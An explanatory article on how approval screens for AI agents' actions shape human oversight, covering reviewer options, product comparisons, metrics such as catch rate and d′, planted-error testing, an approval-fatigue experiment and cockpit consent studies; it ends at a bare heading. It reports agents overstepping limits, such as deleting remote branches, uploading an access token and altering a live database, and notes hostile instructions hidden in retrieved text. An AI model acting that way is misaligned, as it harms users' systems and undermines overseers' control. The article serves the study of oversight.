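# How the options given to reviewers of AI agents' actions affect the quality of their oversight

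## What an approval interface lets a reviewer do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that send email, edit files, run commands or fill in web forms. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot writes, but an agent's actions directly affect the systems around it, a difference that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) stress in an international report on AI safety research. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and the inputs. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is over.

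An approval request pauses that cycle. The software shows a proposed action to a person, the reviewer, and waits for an answer. In OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the pause has four steps. First, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. It then returns a list of pending actions and a saved copy of the agent's state. Next, the application approves or rejects each action, and then the same run resumes from where it stopped. Because the state is saved, the answer can come much later.

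Agents ask for approval because some of their mistakes are hard to reverse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a log of cases in which its agents overstepped. Examples in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and one that tried to alter a live database. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also cites security, because text that an agent retrieves may contain hostile instructions. Its *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends requiring a person's consent so that the agent cannot carry out those instructions on its own.

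The reviewer is often the person who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this gives one person two jobs, getting something done with the agent and supervising it.

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to write to customers about refunds. The agent proposes one action that would send 40 emails, each with a name and an amount. One email lists a refund of $480, but the shop owes that customer $48. Another is addressed to a customer who returned nothing and should not be on the list. The other 38 are correct.

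### Options, evidence and frequency

An affordance is something an interface lets its user do. Approving, rejecting and editing are affordances of an approval screen. People often confuse them with what the screen shows the reviewer and how often it appears.

In the refund example, a screen that reads "Send 40 refund emails?" above an edit button lets the manager correct the $480 but provides no way to find it. If the screen instead shows every name and amount beside the order record, with only yes and no underneath, the manager can find the $480 but can't correct it there. The manager may also read either screen differently early in the day than at the sixtieth request. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises checking the recipient, the price and the proposed action before confirming. For 40 customers that means at least 80 facts, so the advice is useful only if the screen displays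 them or the manager can look them up.

Product changes rarely affect only one of the reviewer's options, evidence, and workload. An edit form has to display the values it lets the reviewer change, so it adds evidence as well as an option. A "don't ask again" button adds an option and reduces the number of later requests. If reviewers catch more errors with one product than with another, the difference can't be attributed to the options until the effects of the display and the workload have been ruled out. In any design, an approval is meaningful only if the system runs the same action it showed the reviewer.

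### What each answer does

Approval runs the action as it stands. All 40 emails go out, the promise of $480 among them, and nobody can recall them.

Rejecting the batch stops all 40 emails, including the 38 correct ones. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, the AWS service for building agents, the user chooses between CONFIRM and DENY, and the function does not run after DENY. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a bare "No" in the main conversation also ends the agent's turn, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the user has to write a new instruction before work continues. A plain no also doesn't show which of the 40 emails were wrong. Because an approve-or-reject prompt offers no other options, rejection creates extra work, and a manager who has spotted only the $480 may reasonably prefer to approve the batch and write one apology.

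How much acceptable work a reviewer blocks by rejecting a tool call depends partly on how the agent groups its actions. LangChain, a company that makes a toolkit for building agents, requires a separate decision for each call. If the agent had proposed 40 calls with one email each, instead of one call with all 40, the manager could have stopped two emails and released 38, but would have had to make 40 decisions instead of one. LangChain offers developers two ways to present such calls. The current default pauses once, lists all the calls, and takes an ordered list of answers. The other, which the company recommends for new agents, pauses separately for each call.

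Editing lets the manager change $480 to $48, delete the stray customer and send the remaining 39 emails at once. According to LangChain's reference pages, an edit in its toolkit can also replace the tool, so an action that sends mail could become one that saves drafts, if the application has such a tool. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates editing with a personnel assistant that books leave. The employee gets a form with the number of days and the start date, notices that the leave begins on a Sunday, and corrects it before submitting.

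A reviewer who edits an agent's action can introduce an error as well as remove one. LangChain warns that a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again, or do something else unexpected. For instance, an agent that planned 40 emails but has a record of only 39 after an edit could try to send the last one. In the one-pause-per-call mode, LangChain's software by default adds a note for the model that a human reviewer replaced the call. In the AWS example, the agent checks the employee's leave balance before the form appears, so if the employee then changes 3 days to 100, only the company's own booking system can catch it.

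By writing a comment, a reviewer can tell the agent what was wrong and leave the agent to fix it. If the manager rejects the batch and writes "the amount for one customer should be $48, and take the customer with no return off the list", Claude Code passes the text to the model as the reason for the denial, and the agent keeps working. The agent will probably propose a second batch, which the manager has to check again because the agent may have changed more than those two entries.

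A reviewer's comment may not have the effect they expect. Claude Code also accepts a comment with "Yes", but it runs the action first and delivers the comment after the result. If a manager chose "Yes" and added "but leave out the last customer", the agent would receive that instruction after the email had been sent. LangChain offers an answer named "respond", intended for cases where the agent has asked a person a question. The model receives the response as the result of a successful tool call, so LangChain tells developers not to use "respond" for refusals. If a reviewer entered "Do not send these" as a response, the model would receive it as the output of a successful send.

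Taking over means that the person does some or all of the work. The manager opens the mail program and sends the 39 correct emails by hand. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that operates a web browser, lets users take control of the browser at any point, edit the plan beforehand and approve consequential actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using it and observe in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that users have to find and define an error before they can correct it. This also applies to editing and commenting. A manager who has not noticed the $480 will leave it in the edit form, fail to mention it in the comment and perhaps copy it into the hand-written email.

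A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions. If the manager answers the refund request with "always allow", both faulty emails go out now, and next month's batch goes out without a request for approval. Narrower rules can catch some errors. For example, a developer using LangChain can make the agent pause only for tool calls with certain inputs. If each call sends one email, a rule to ask about any refund above $200 would stop the $480 email but miss the email to the wrong customer if that refund were $200 or less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes rules that restrict an email tool to addresses at one domain. Such a rule works well for internal mail but does little for customers whose addresses are at many domains.

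### Which products offer which options

Every product in the table below lets a reviewer approve or reject an action, but their other options differ. The entries are based on the makers' documentation in late 2026.

| Product | Edit the action | Comment or reason | Standing rule at the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | For plans; not on the command prompt | With yes or no, on most prompts | Yes |
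| Claude Agent SDK | Yes | With a rejection | Yes |
| LangChain human-in-the-loop middleware | Yes | With a rejection | No; the developer decides which calls pause |
| Bedrock Agents, user confirmation | No | No | No |
| Bedrock Agents, return of control | Yes, if the application provides a form | Yes, if the application provides for it | No |
| ChatGPT approval card | Not among the listed controls | Not among the listed controls | Yes, for some accounts and actions |
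| OpenAI Agents SDK | Not part of the approval step | With a rejection | Yes, for the rest of the run |

Several of these are kits for developers, and reviewers get a kit's options only if the developer builds them into the interface. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has the longest list of options: approving, approving with changes, approving and remembering, rejecting, suggesting an alternative, and redirecting the agent with a new instruction. The sample code beside that list prompts for "y" or "n" and treats anything other than "y" as a refusal. LangChain also lets the developer choose which responses to allow for each tool. In its example, the reviewer can give any of the four responses to a file write but can only approve or reject a database command.

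Bedrock's "return of control" differs from its confirmation feature in that the developer's application runs the action. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer* explains that the agent sends the details it has gathered to the application instead of passing them on for execution. The application can then show the user an editable form and carry out the version the user settles on. AWS notes that this takes more development work than a yes-or-no confirmation, which is one reason the simpler prompt persists.

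Claude Code's prompt for a shell command has four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same code repository, whereas permission to modify files expires when the session ends. Many users no longer see this prompt, because current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. A developer who wants to answer most requests personally has to choose Manual mode.

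The options OpenAI gives reviewers vary by product. The approval card in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* can include denying, allowing once, allowing low-risk actions from then on, and always allowing. OpenAI withholds "always allow" from members of managed workspaces and from actions that need extra safety review. It offers editing elsewhere, in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, where it invites users to revise a drafted reply before they send it. According to OpenAI (2026), users of Codex, its coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but a setting described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* routes eligible ones to a reviewing agent instead. According to OpenAI's guide to the Agents SDK, developers who use the kit can attach a message to a rejection, or approve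 or reject a tool for the rest of a run. The older ChatGPT agent had a "Take over browser" command, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the product is no longer available.

### Why a reviewer might approve without looking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. For example, a driver follows the navigation system past a closure sign and onto the closed road. The manager sees $480, assumes the agent took the figure from the order record, and does not open the record.

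People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Most web users, for example, now click through cookie notices without reading them. Software companies call this effect approval fatigue in their own products. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's manual prompts, and it gave approval fatigue as a reason for building auto mode.

Anchoring is the influence of a first value or draft on later judgment. The asking price of a used car shapes the buyer's offer even when the buyer knows the seller inflated it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same effect in oversight, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The manager who starts from the agent's list checks whether its 40 entries look right. If the manager started from the returns ledger instead, they would work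 out whom the shop owes money and might also find a customer the agent had left out.

These tendencies may need different remedies. Fewer requests should help with habituation, but automation bias can affect a reviewer's decision on even the first one. Anchoring can affect a reviewer who is paying full attention, and an edit form may strengthen it because the agent's values are already filled in.

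AWS says its editable form improves accuracy and user trust, but it reports no measurement of either. One can improve without the other. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a redesigned display of an agent's work, the participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. That experiment changed what people saw rather than what they could do, so it doesn't show whether richer options make people check more or only feel more in control.

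## How to tell careful review from rubber-stamping

A product team that adds an edit button or a comment box might judge the result by the approval rate, the share of requests that reviewers approve. This rate doesn't show which requests reviewers rejected, so a drop from 97% to 90% suggests more checking but doesn't confirm it.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Reviewer A reads every request and rejects 30, of which 15 are harmful. Reviewer B rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both reviewers approve 97% of the requests.

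The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that a reviewer stops or corrects. A catches 15 out of 20, or 75%. B, who rejects at random, catches an average of 0.6, or 3%, and catches none slightly more than half the time. The false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer stops. A's is 15 out of 980, or 1.5%, and B's is about 3%.

A very high approval rate can also be correct. If an agent makes no mistakes, the right rate is 100%. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's manual prompts, which could mean that the users are careful, that they are careless, or that the agent rarely errs.

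A decline in how often people disagree with an agent is also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking it as a possible sign of growing acquiescence, but people would also disagree less if the agent improved. Users may also shift to other ways of checking. According to Anthropic data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often.

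### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case is separate from how readily they raise the alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that each request looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Harmful requests look worse on average than sound ones, but some sound requests look odd and some harmful ones look fine. The reviewer rejects any request that looks worse than some threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and it reflects how readily the reviewer rejects requests in general. The higher c is, the worse a request has to look before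 the reviewer rejects it.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in the terms used here are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For reviewer A, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(1.5%) is −2.16, so d′ is about 2.8. Reviewer B's two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. It is also 0 for anyone who rejects at random, no matter how often they reject.

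The third column below shows what happens if reviewer A becomes more willing to reject requests but no better at telling harmful ones from sound ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) | A, readier to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, of 20 | 15 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Sound requests rejected, of 980 | 15 | 29.4 | 59 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 3% | 90% |
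| False rejection rate | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| d′ | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| c | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

A's catch rate rises to 90%, but A now stops about four times as many sound requests. If a new interface led B to reject 300 requests at random instead of 30, B's catch rate would rise from 3% to 30%, but d′ would still be 0. So when an interface makes people reject more, a higher catch rate alone isn't evidence that they are better at telling bad requests from sound ones. Evaluators also have to measure the false rejection rate.

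Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often reviewers stopped unsafe requests and how often they stopped legitimate ones. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests, half of which were unsafe, using one of four screens. With the plainest screen, participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of legitimate ones. With the most informative, they stopped 76% and 14%. Participants with the most informative screen were better at telling the requests apart (d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the plainest) and readier to reject them (c of about 0.2, compared with 0.75). At the plainest screen's d′, reviewers who stopped 14% of legitimate requests would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones. About 12 of the 31 points of improvement therefore come from rejecting more, and the other 19 from better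 discrimination, though this is a rough calculation that pools 20 people per screen.

Extra information might sometimes affect only the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that when language models oversee other models, a longer record of an agent's steps gives the overseer more to doubt, so it rejects more correct work without necessarily detecting more errors.

The criterion should be lower where a harmful action would do serious damage and a needless rejection would do little. The best criterion also depends on whether the reviewer or the AI is more often right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who receive advice from an AI system and finds that leaning towards acceptance helps when the system is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

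All of these calculations require knowing which requests were harmful. In ordinary use nobody knows this, so deployers, the organisations that use the agents, rely instead on measures they can take from a log or a questionnaire.

### Time, edits, evidence, comprehension and confidence

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested several of these measures against known errors. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks did not detect. Participants could read, edit and run the code and question the agent before handing it over, which is more freedom than most approval requests give. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results and handed over faulty code in the other 43.

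**Time per decision** was among the more informative measures. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of that gap is probably time spent repairing the code after finding the problem. Time is less useful for comparing interfaces, because a clear display can make careful review faster. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 39 seconds with a chronological log and 33 seconds with a display that organised the same facts. The faster group approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests, although the difference could be due to chance. Recorded review time also includes any time the reviewer spends away from the screen with a prompt open.

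**Edit rate** depends on the agent as much as on the reviewer, since good proposals need few edits. It is also always zero when reviewers can only approve or reject, so it can't show whether adding an edit button improved review. And a reviewer may edit one thing while missing another, like the shop manager who softens the greeting in the refund emails but still sends the $480 promise.

**The size of edits** is also a poor sign of careful review. Correcting $480 to $48 takes one deleted character, whereas a new greeting in 40 emails changes hundreds. Dissanayake and colleagues found that neither typing speed nor deletions distinguished caught defects from missed ones. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

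**Evidence opened** shows that a reviewer looked at something, but it may have been the wrong thing. Participants did at least one check beyond the mandatory one in 65 of the 71 cases. Only 35 cases included a check aimed at the task's requirements that produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 5 of those the participant misread it. One task asked for a program that totals a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would have given a correct result, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero.

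**Comprehension questions** test whether reviewers understood what they approved. In the Hossain experiment, comprehension rose from 57% with the plainest screen to 82% with the most informative, and the catch rate rose with it. Even so, the group that scored 82% approved 24% of unsafe requests. The questions cover only what their writer thought of. A question asked before the decision may also direct the reviewer to a fact they would otherwise have skipped, in which case the score partly measures the effect of the question.

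**Stated confidence** was the weakest guide in the programming study. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's reviews with each other, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Finding a defect may also have persuaded participants that they had been thorough.

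### Planted errors

A planted error is a wrong or harmful proposal that researchers or a deployer insert to see whether reviewers notice it. Because the testers know which proposals are wrong, they can calculate the catch rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers reject. If they also mix in requests known to be sound, they can calculate the false rejection rate, the share of those that reviewers reject. In live use, the software must block the planted action whatever the reviewer answers. For example, the online shop could show its manager a refund for a customer who never ordered anything, and block the email even if the manager approved it.

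Airports have long used this method. Software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags, records whether the security officer notices, and gives immediate feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this method. Under European rules, officers at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Officers at the airport studied caught 88% of the projected threats.

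That figure may overstate how well officers would catch real threats. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Officers who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Planted agent actions could have similar giveaways, such as a customer name in a format the shop never uses.

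The method also takes many trials. To estimate a catch rate of about 75% to within 10 percentage points, a deployer needs roughly 70 planted errors. If one request in 100 contains a planted error, that takes about 7,000 requests, and each planted error uses some of the reviewer's time.

The score also depends on which errors reviewers are given. In the programming study, the catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. An edit button belongs to the third factor, so to isolate its effect an experimenter has to hold the first two constant by giving comparable reviewers the same errors.

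Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and that airports project images of threats partly to counteract this. These test images therefore change the behaviour they are used to measure. Hossain's participants, for whom an average of half the requests were unsafe, may have been more suspicious than someone who sees one unsafe request in fifty.

Reviewers who expect a test may behave differently. The programmers in the Dissanayake study saw their results after three tasks. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before that and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to check, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they recognised the defect more often. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap". Practice could explain part of the gain, so the experiment doesn't show how much was due to suspicion.

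What reviewers know about a test also matters. Airport officers know that projected threats will appear, but not when, and this uncertainty may keep them attentive during ordinary work. More specific knowledge can invalidate the test. In 2006, while US government inspectors were covertly testing airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent an email to 388 addresses describing the testers and their method of altering the date on boarding passes. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) concluded that advance notice distorts results and makes them useless for comparing airports. The TSA disputed that it had compromised the tests.

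### What recent proposals ask deployers to record

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating oversight by detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, rather than by whether an approval button exists. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to verify it. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but not that they catch errors. An empirical test can show whether they do, but it needs specialists, and its results may not apply in another workplace.

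*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to record each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why, and to give reviewers manageable caseloads. It lists planted errors, which it calls "mystery shopping", only as an option.

The most detailed proposal is a working draft for banks and other financial firms. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document in which a firm states how independently its agent works and supplies the evidence. A firm that claims a person approves every material action would record:

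- approval latency, meaning how long reviewers take to answer
- the edit rate and the rejection rate
- whether the screen names the resource the action will affect and shows the consequences
- the quality of a sample of past reviews
- the results of habituation tests, in which the firm plants harmless but materially wrong proposals and blocks them before they take effect

If the log shows that reviewers approve by reflex, the firm has to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its software still requires approval. But reviewers can easily make the first two records look good without reviewing carefully. Reviewer B could wait a minute before each answer, reject 3% at random and occasionally change a word. Only the sampled reviews and the planted errors would reveal that B was not reading.

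Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and that reviewers need protection against the results being used to punish them. They have not yet validated any thresholds for these indicators. They also leave open which patterns in an approval log show careful review, and whether habituation tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real operations.

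## Approving or rejecting: evidence from coding agents and cockpits

The usual argument against the approve-or-reject prompt is that it leads to rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve actions without doing the checks that could have led them to reject.

1. Most of an agent's proposals are sound, so a reviewer who checks carefully usually finds nothing wrong.
2. Approving takes less effort than any other answer.
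3. Rejecting stops the work, including the parts that were fine.
4. Every approval that ends well makes the next one more automatic.

If all four hold, a reviewer with two possible answers will drift towards always giving the same one, even to the rare harmful request.

However, only the premise about rejection depends directly on the options. Adding an edit button doesn't change how sound an agent's proposals are, and approving is still the quickest response when there are five to choose from. Repetition can dull reviewers' attention whatever options they have. If reviewers miss errors mainly because errors are rare, checking is slow and prompts are frequent, adding options won't help much.

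### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the company's earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the higher number as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

Like the 93%, that number could mean that the agent rarely errs, and Claude's proposals do seem to be mostly safe. To test its automated check, Anthropic assembled only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, since each required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record it. If fewer than 3 in 100 requests are dangerous, some of the 3% that users reject must be safe actions they didn't want.

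The rise from 93% to 97% means that rejections fell from 7 in 100 to 3. Users may have become less attentive, but better models or a change in who still sees the prompts would have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same kinds of prompt and user both times.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so the approvals aren't a fixed habit of agreeing with the agent. The premise that most requests are sound is therefore well supported, but approval rates don't show whether people check each one.

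### What checking and rejecting cost

Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. At 36 seconds each, roughly the pace of the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewing 100 requests takes an hour, while clicking "yes" 100 times takes a minute or two.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that careful review stops three quarters of the harmful ones. The reviewer has to check about 1,330 requests to stop one harmful request, which takes more than 13 hours. That time is well spent if the likely harm is the loss of a customer database, but not if it is an overwritten scratch file. Approving quickly can be sensible for some kinds of work, but a reviewer has to read at least part of a request to know which kind it involves.

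An edit button would not shorten those 13 hours, because the time goes into looking for errors and not into fixing them.

How much a reviewer loses by rejecting an action depends on the options available, but the reviewer faces that loss only after suspecting that something is wrong. The loss can explain why the shop manager in the refund example notices the $480, lets the batch go through and plans to apologise. It can't easily explain why anyone would approve a command that wipes a disk, since stopping that command loses no useful work. The loss might still have an indirect effect, since a reviewer who expects to approve everything has little reason to look.

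### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested what happens when a dangerous request does appear. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

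Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people rejected 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
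| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a rejection by either the tester or the check had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone, and missed 110. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

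The catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This directly supports the premise about repetition. Habituation during the session could explain the drop but not the low starting rate, though some testers had probably already grown used to such prompts in their ordinary jobs.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

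Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so the decline has two possible explanations. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands throughout, the same as the share of prompts that ordinary users reject, their sensitivity, d′, fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, close to the score of someone who answers at random. If their rejection rate for safe commands instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9. In that case, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones as well as before, though never very well, and had only become more willing to approve commands.

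### Objections to the experiment

The testers had no stake in the outcome. A developer who would never let an agent delete a company's repository might reasonably let it delete a research vendor's practice folder. This probably lowered the catch rate, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants in two other experiments had no stake either and did better. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 39% of hidden defects, and Hossain's volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest screen.

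Hossain's volunteers could only approve or deny, yet those with the most informative display stopped 76% of unsafe requests. Reviewers can evidently be fairly careful with only two options. Unlike Anthropic's testers, though, the volunteers had no other task to finish and often met unsafe requests, so they had time and reason to check.

Anthropic has some evidence from users with their own work at stake. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did. The sample also excludes unflagged sessions.

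Anthropic describes the commands as "clearly dangerous", but its article gives no examples. Some commands look alarming to a security engineer and ordinary to a web developer. If many of the commands were like that, the testers may have read them without understanding them. An explanation on the screen would address that problem, whereas a tester who never read the command needs a reason to stop and read it.

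Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that contains the automated check and published the experiment to justify making that check the default. The outside vendor's role offers some protection against bias, and the gap of 75 percentage points is too large to result from small choices in the analysis. But Anthropic chose a single measure on which the check does well. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a software developer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

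The experiment had no comparison group, which is its most serious limitation for the question of options. Every tester answered the same kind of prompt, so nobody knows how many would have caught the command if they'd had an edit field, a box for reasons or a button to ask the agent for an explanation. Anthropic also doesn't say which options the testers had. Claude Code's ordinary prompt lets users add comments and set standing rules as well as approve or reject. If the testers could do this too, the experiment is evidence that those extra options don't prevent rubber-stamping.

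### Consent in the cockpit

Aviation researchers studied approval of automated proposals decades before AI agents existed. In what they call management by consent, the automation proposes an action and cannot carry it out until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, the automation can act on its own, and the pilot has to intervene to stop it. If a pilot consents without checking, the action goes ahead unchecked, just as it does under management by exception when the pilot does nothing.

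In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred to be asked for consent, most often because it kept them in control. They leaned towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little, which is when checking takes the most effort relative to what it protects. In the same survey, 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

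Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether consent gives pilots the control they want. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions about altitude and route. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot could stop by refusing or intervening. The researchers varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display design.

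Some conflicts were in the goal. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of a controller clearing an aircraft to "descend" to an altitude above its current one. Other conflicts were in the implementation, where the clearance was fine but the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or carried out the clearance in an undesirable way.

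Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did worse under time pressure. They were especially poor at detecting conflicts in implementation, and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, attributes this to how pilots monitor. In highly automated cockpits, they no longer scan all the instruments but check the few indications that should change if the system is doing what they asked. Suppose a controller moves an aircraft to a parallel runway and the pilot enters the change. Some flight computers are programmed to treat a new runway as requiring a new descent, so they delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed but doesn't look for missing restrictions, because nothing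 suggested that they would disappear.

Reviewers of agents face the same difficulty. A user might ask an agent to clean up old branches in a code repository, and the agent might propose a command that deletes them from the user's own machine, as requested, but also from the shared server. A reviewer who looks for the requested deletion will find it, but must also notice the extra one to catch the error.

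Trust also affected detection. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found poorer detection among pilots with high trust in air traffic control and among pilots with low trust in automation. Distrusting the automation evidently didn't make pilots better at checking it. The first result is easier to apply to AI agents. People who trust the source of an instruction may not examine how the system interprets it, and an agent's instructions often come from the reviewer.

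### Loading a clearance by hand or automatically

An air traffic controller can send a clearance to the cockpit as text over a data link. The pilot may have to type it into the flight computer, or the computer may load it automatically. Typing is slower but forces the pilot to handle each value.

Two sets of experiments give conflicting results about which is safer. In the simulator study that Olson reviews, pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they knew less about their current altitude and reacted late, and some tried to troubleshoot the autopilot because they wrongly thought it was faulty.

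An earlier study by Hahn and Hansman, *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, came to a different result. They gave aircrews changes to their clearances by voice, as text or as graphics. The number of errors crews detected and the crews' preferences suggested that automatic programming might be better than manual. The researchers believe that it relieved crews of mental work and let them think about what the clearance meant for the flight. Reading the clearance back also seemed to help, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

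Olson's own review offers a way to reconcile the two, which is that automation helps when the effort it saves outweighs the awareness it takes away. Typing in an altitude makes a pilot look at the number, which is useful if the number is wrong, but it also draws attention away from the wider situation, which hurts if the number is valid but leads towards a storm. Similarly, typing 40 refund amounts might help the shop manager notice the $480 but leave less attention for checking whether every customer should be on the list.

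### Following a wrong instruction

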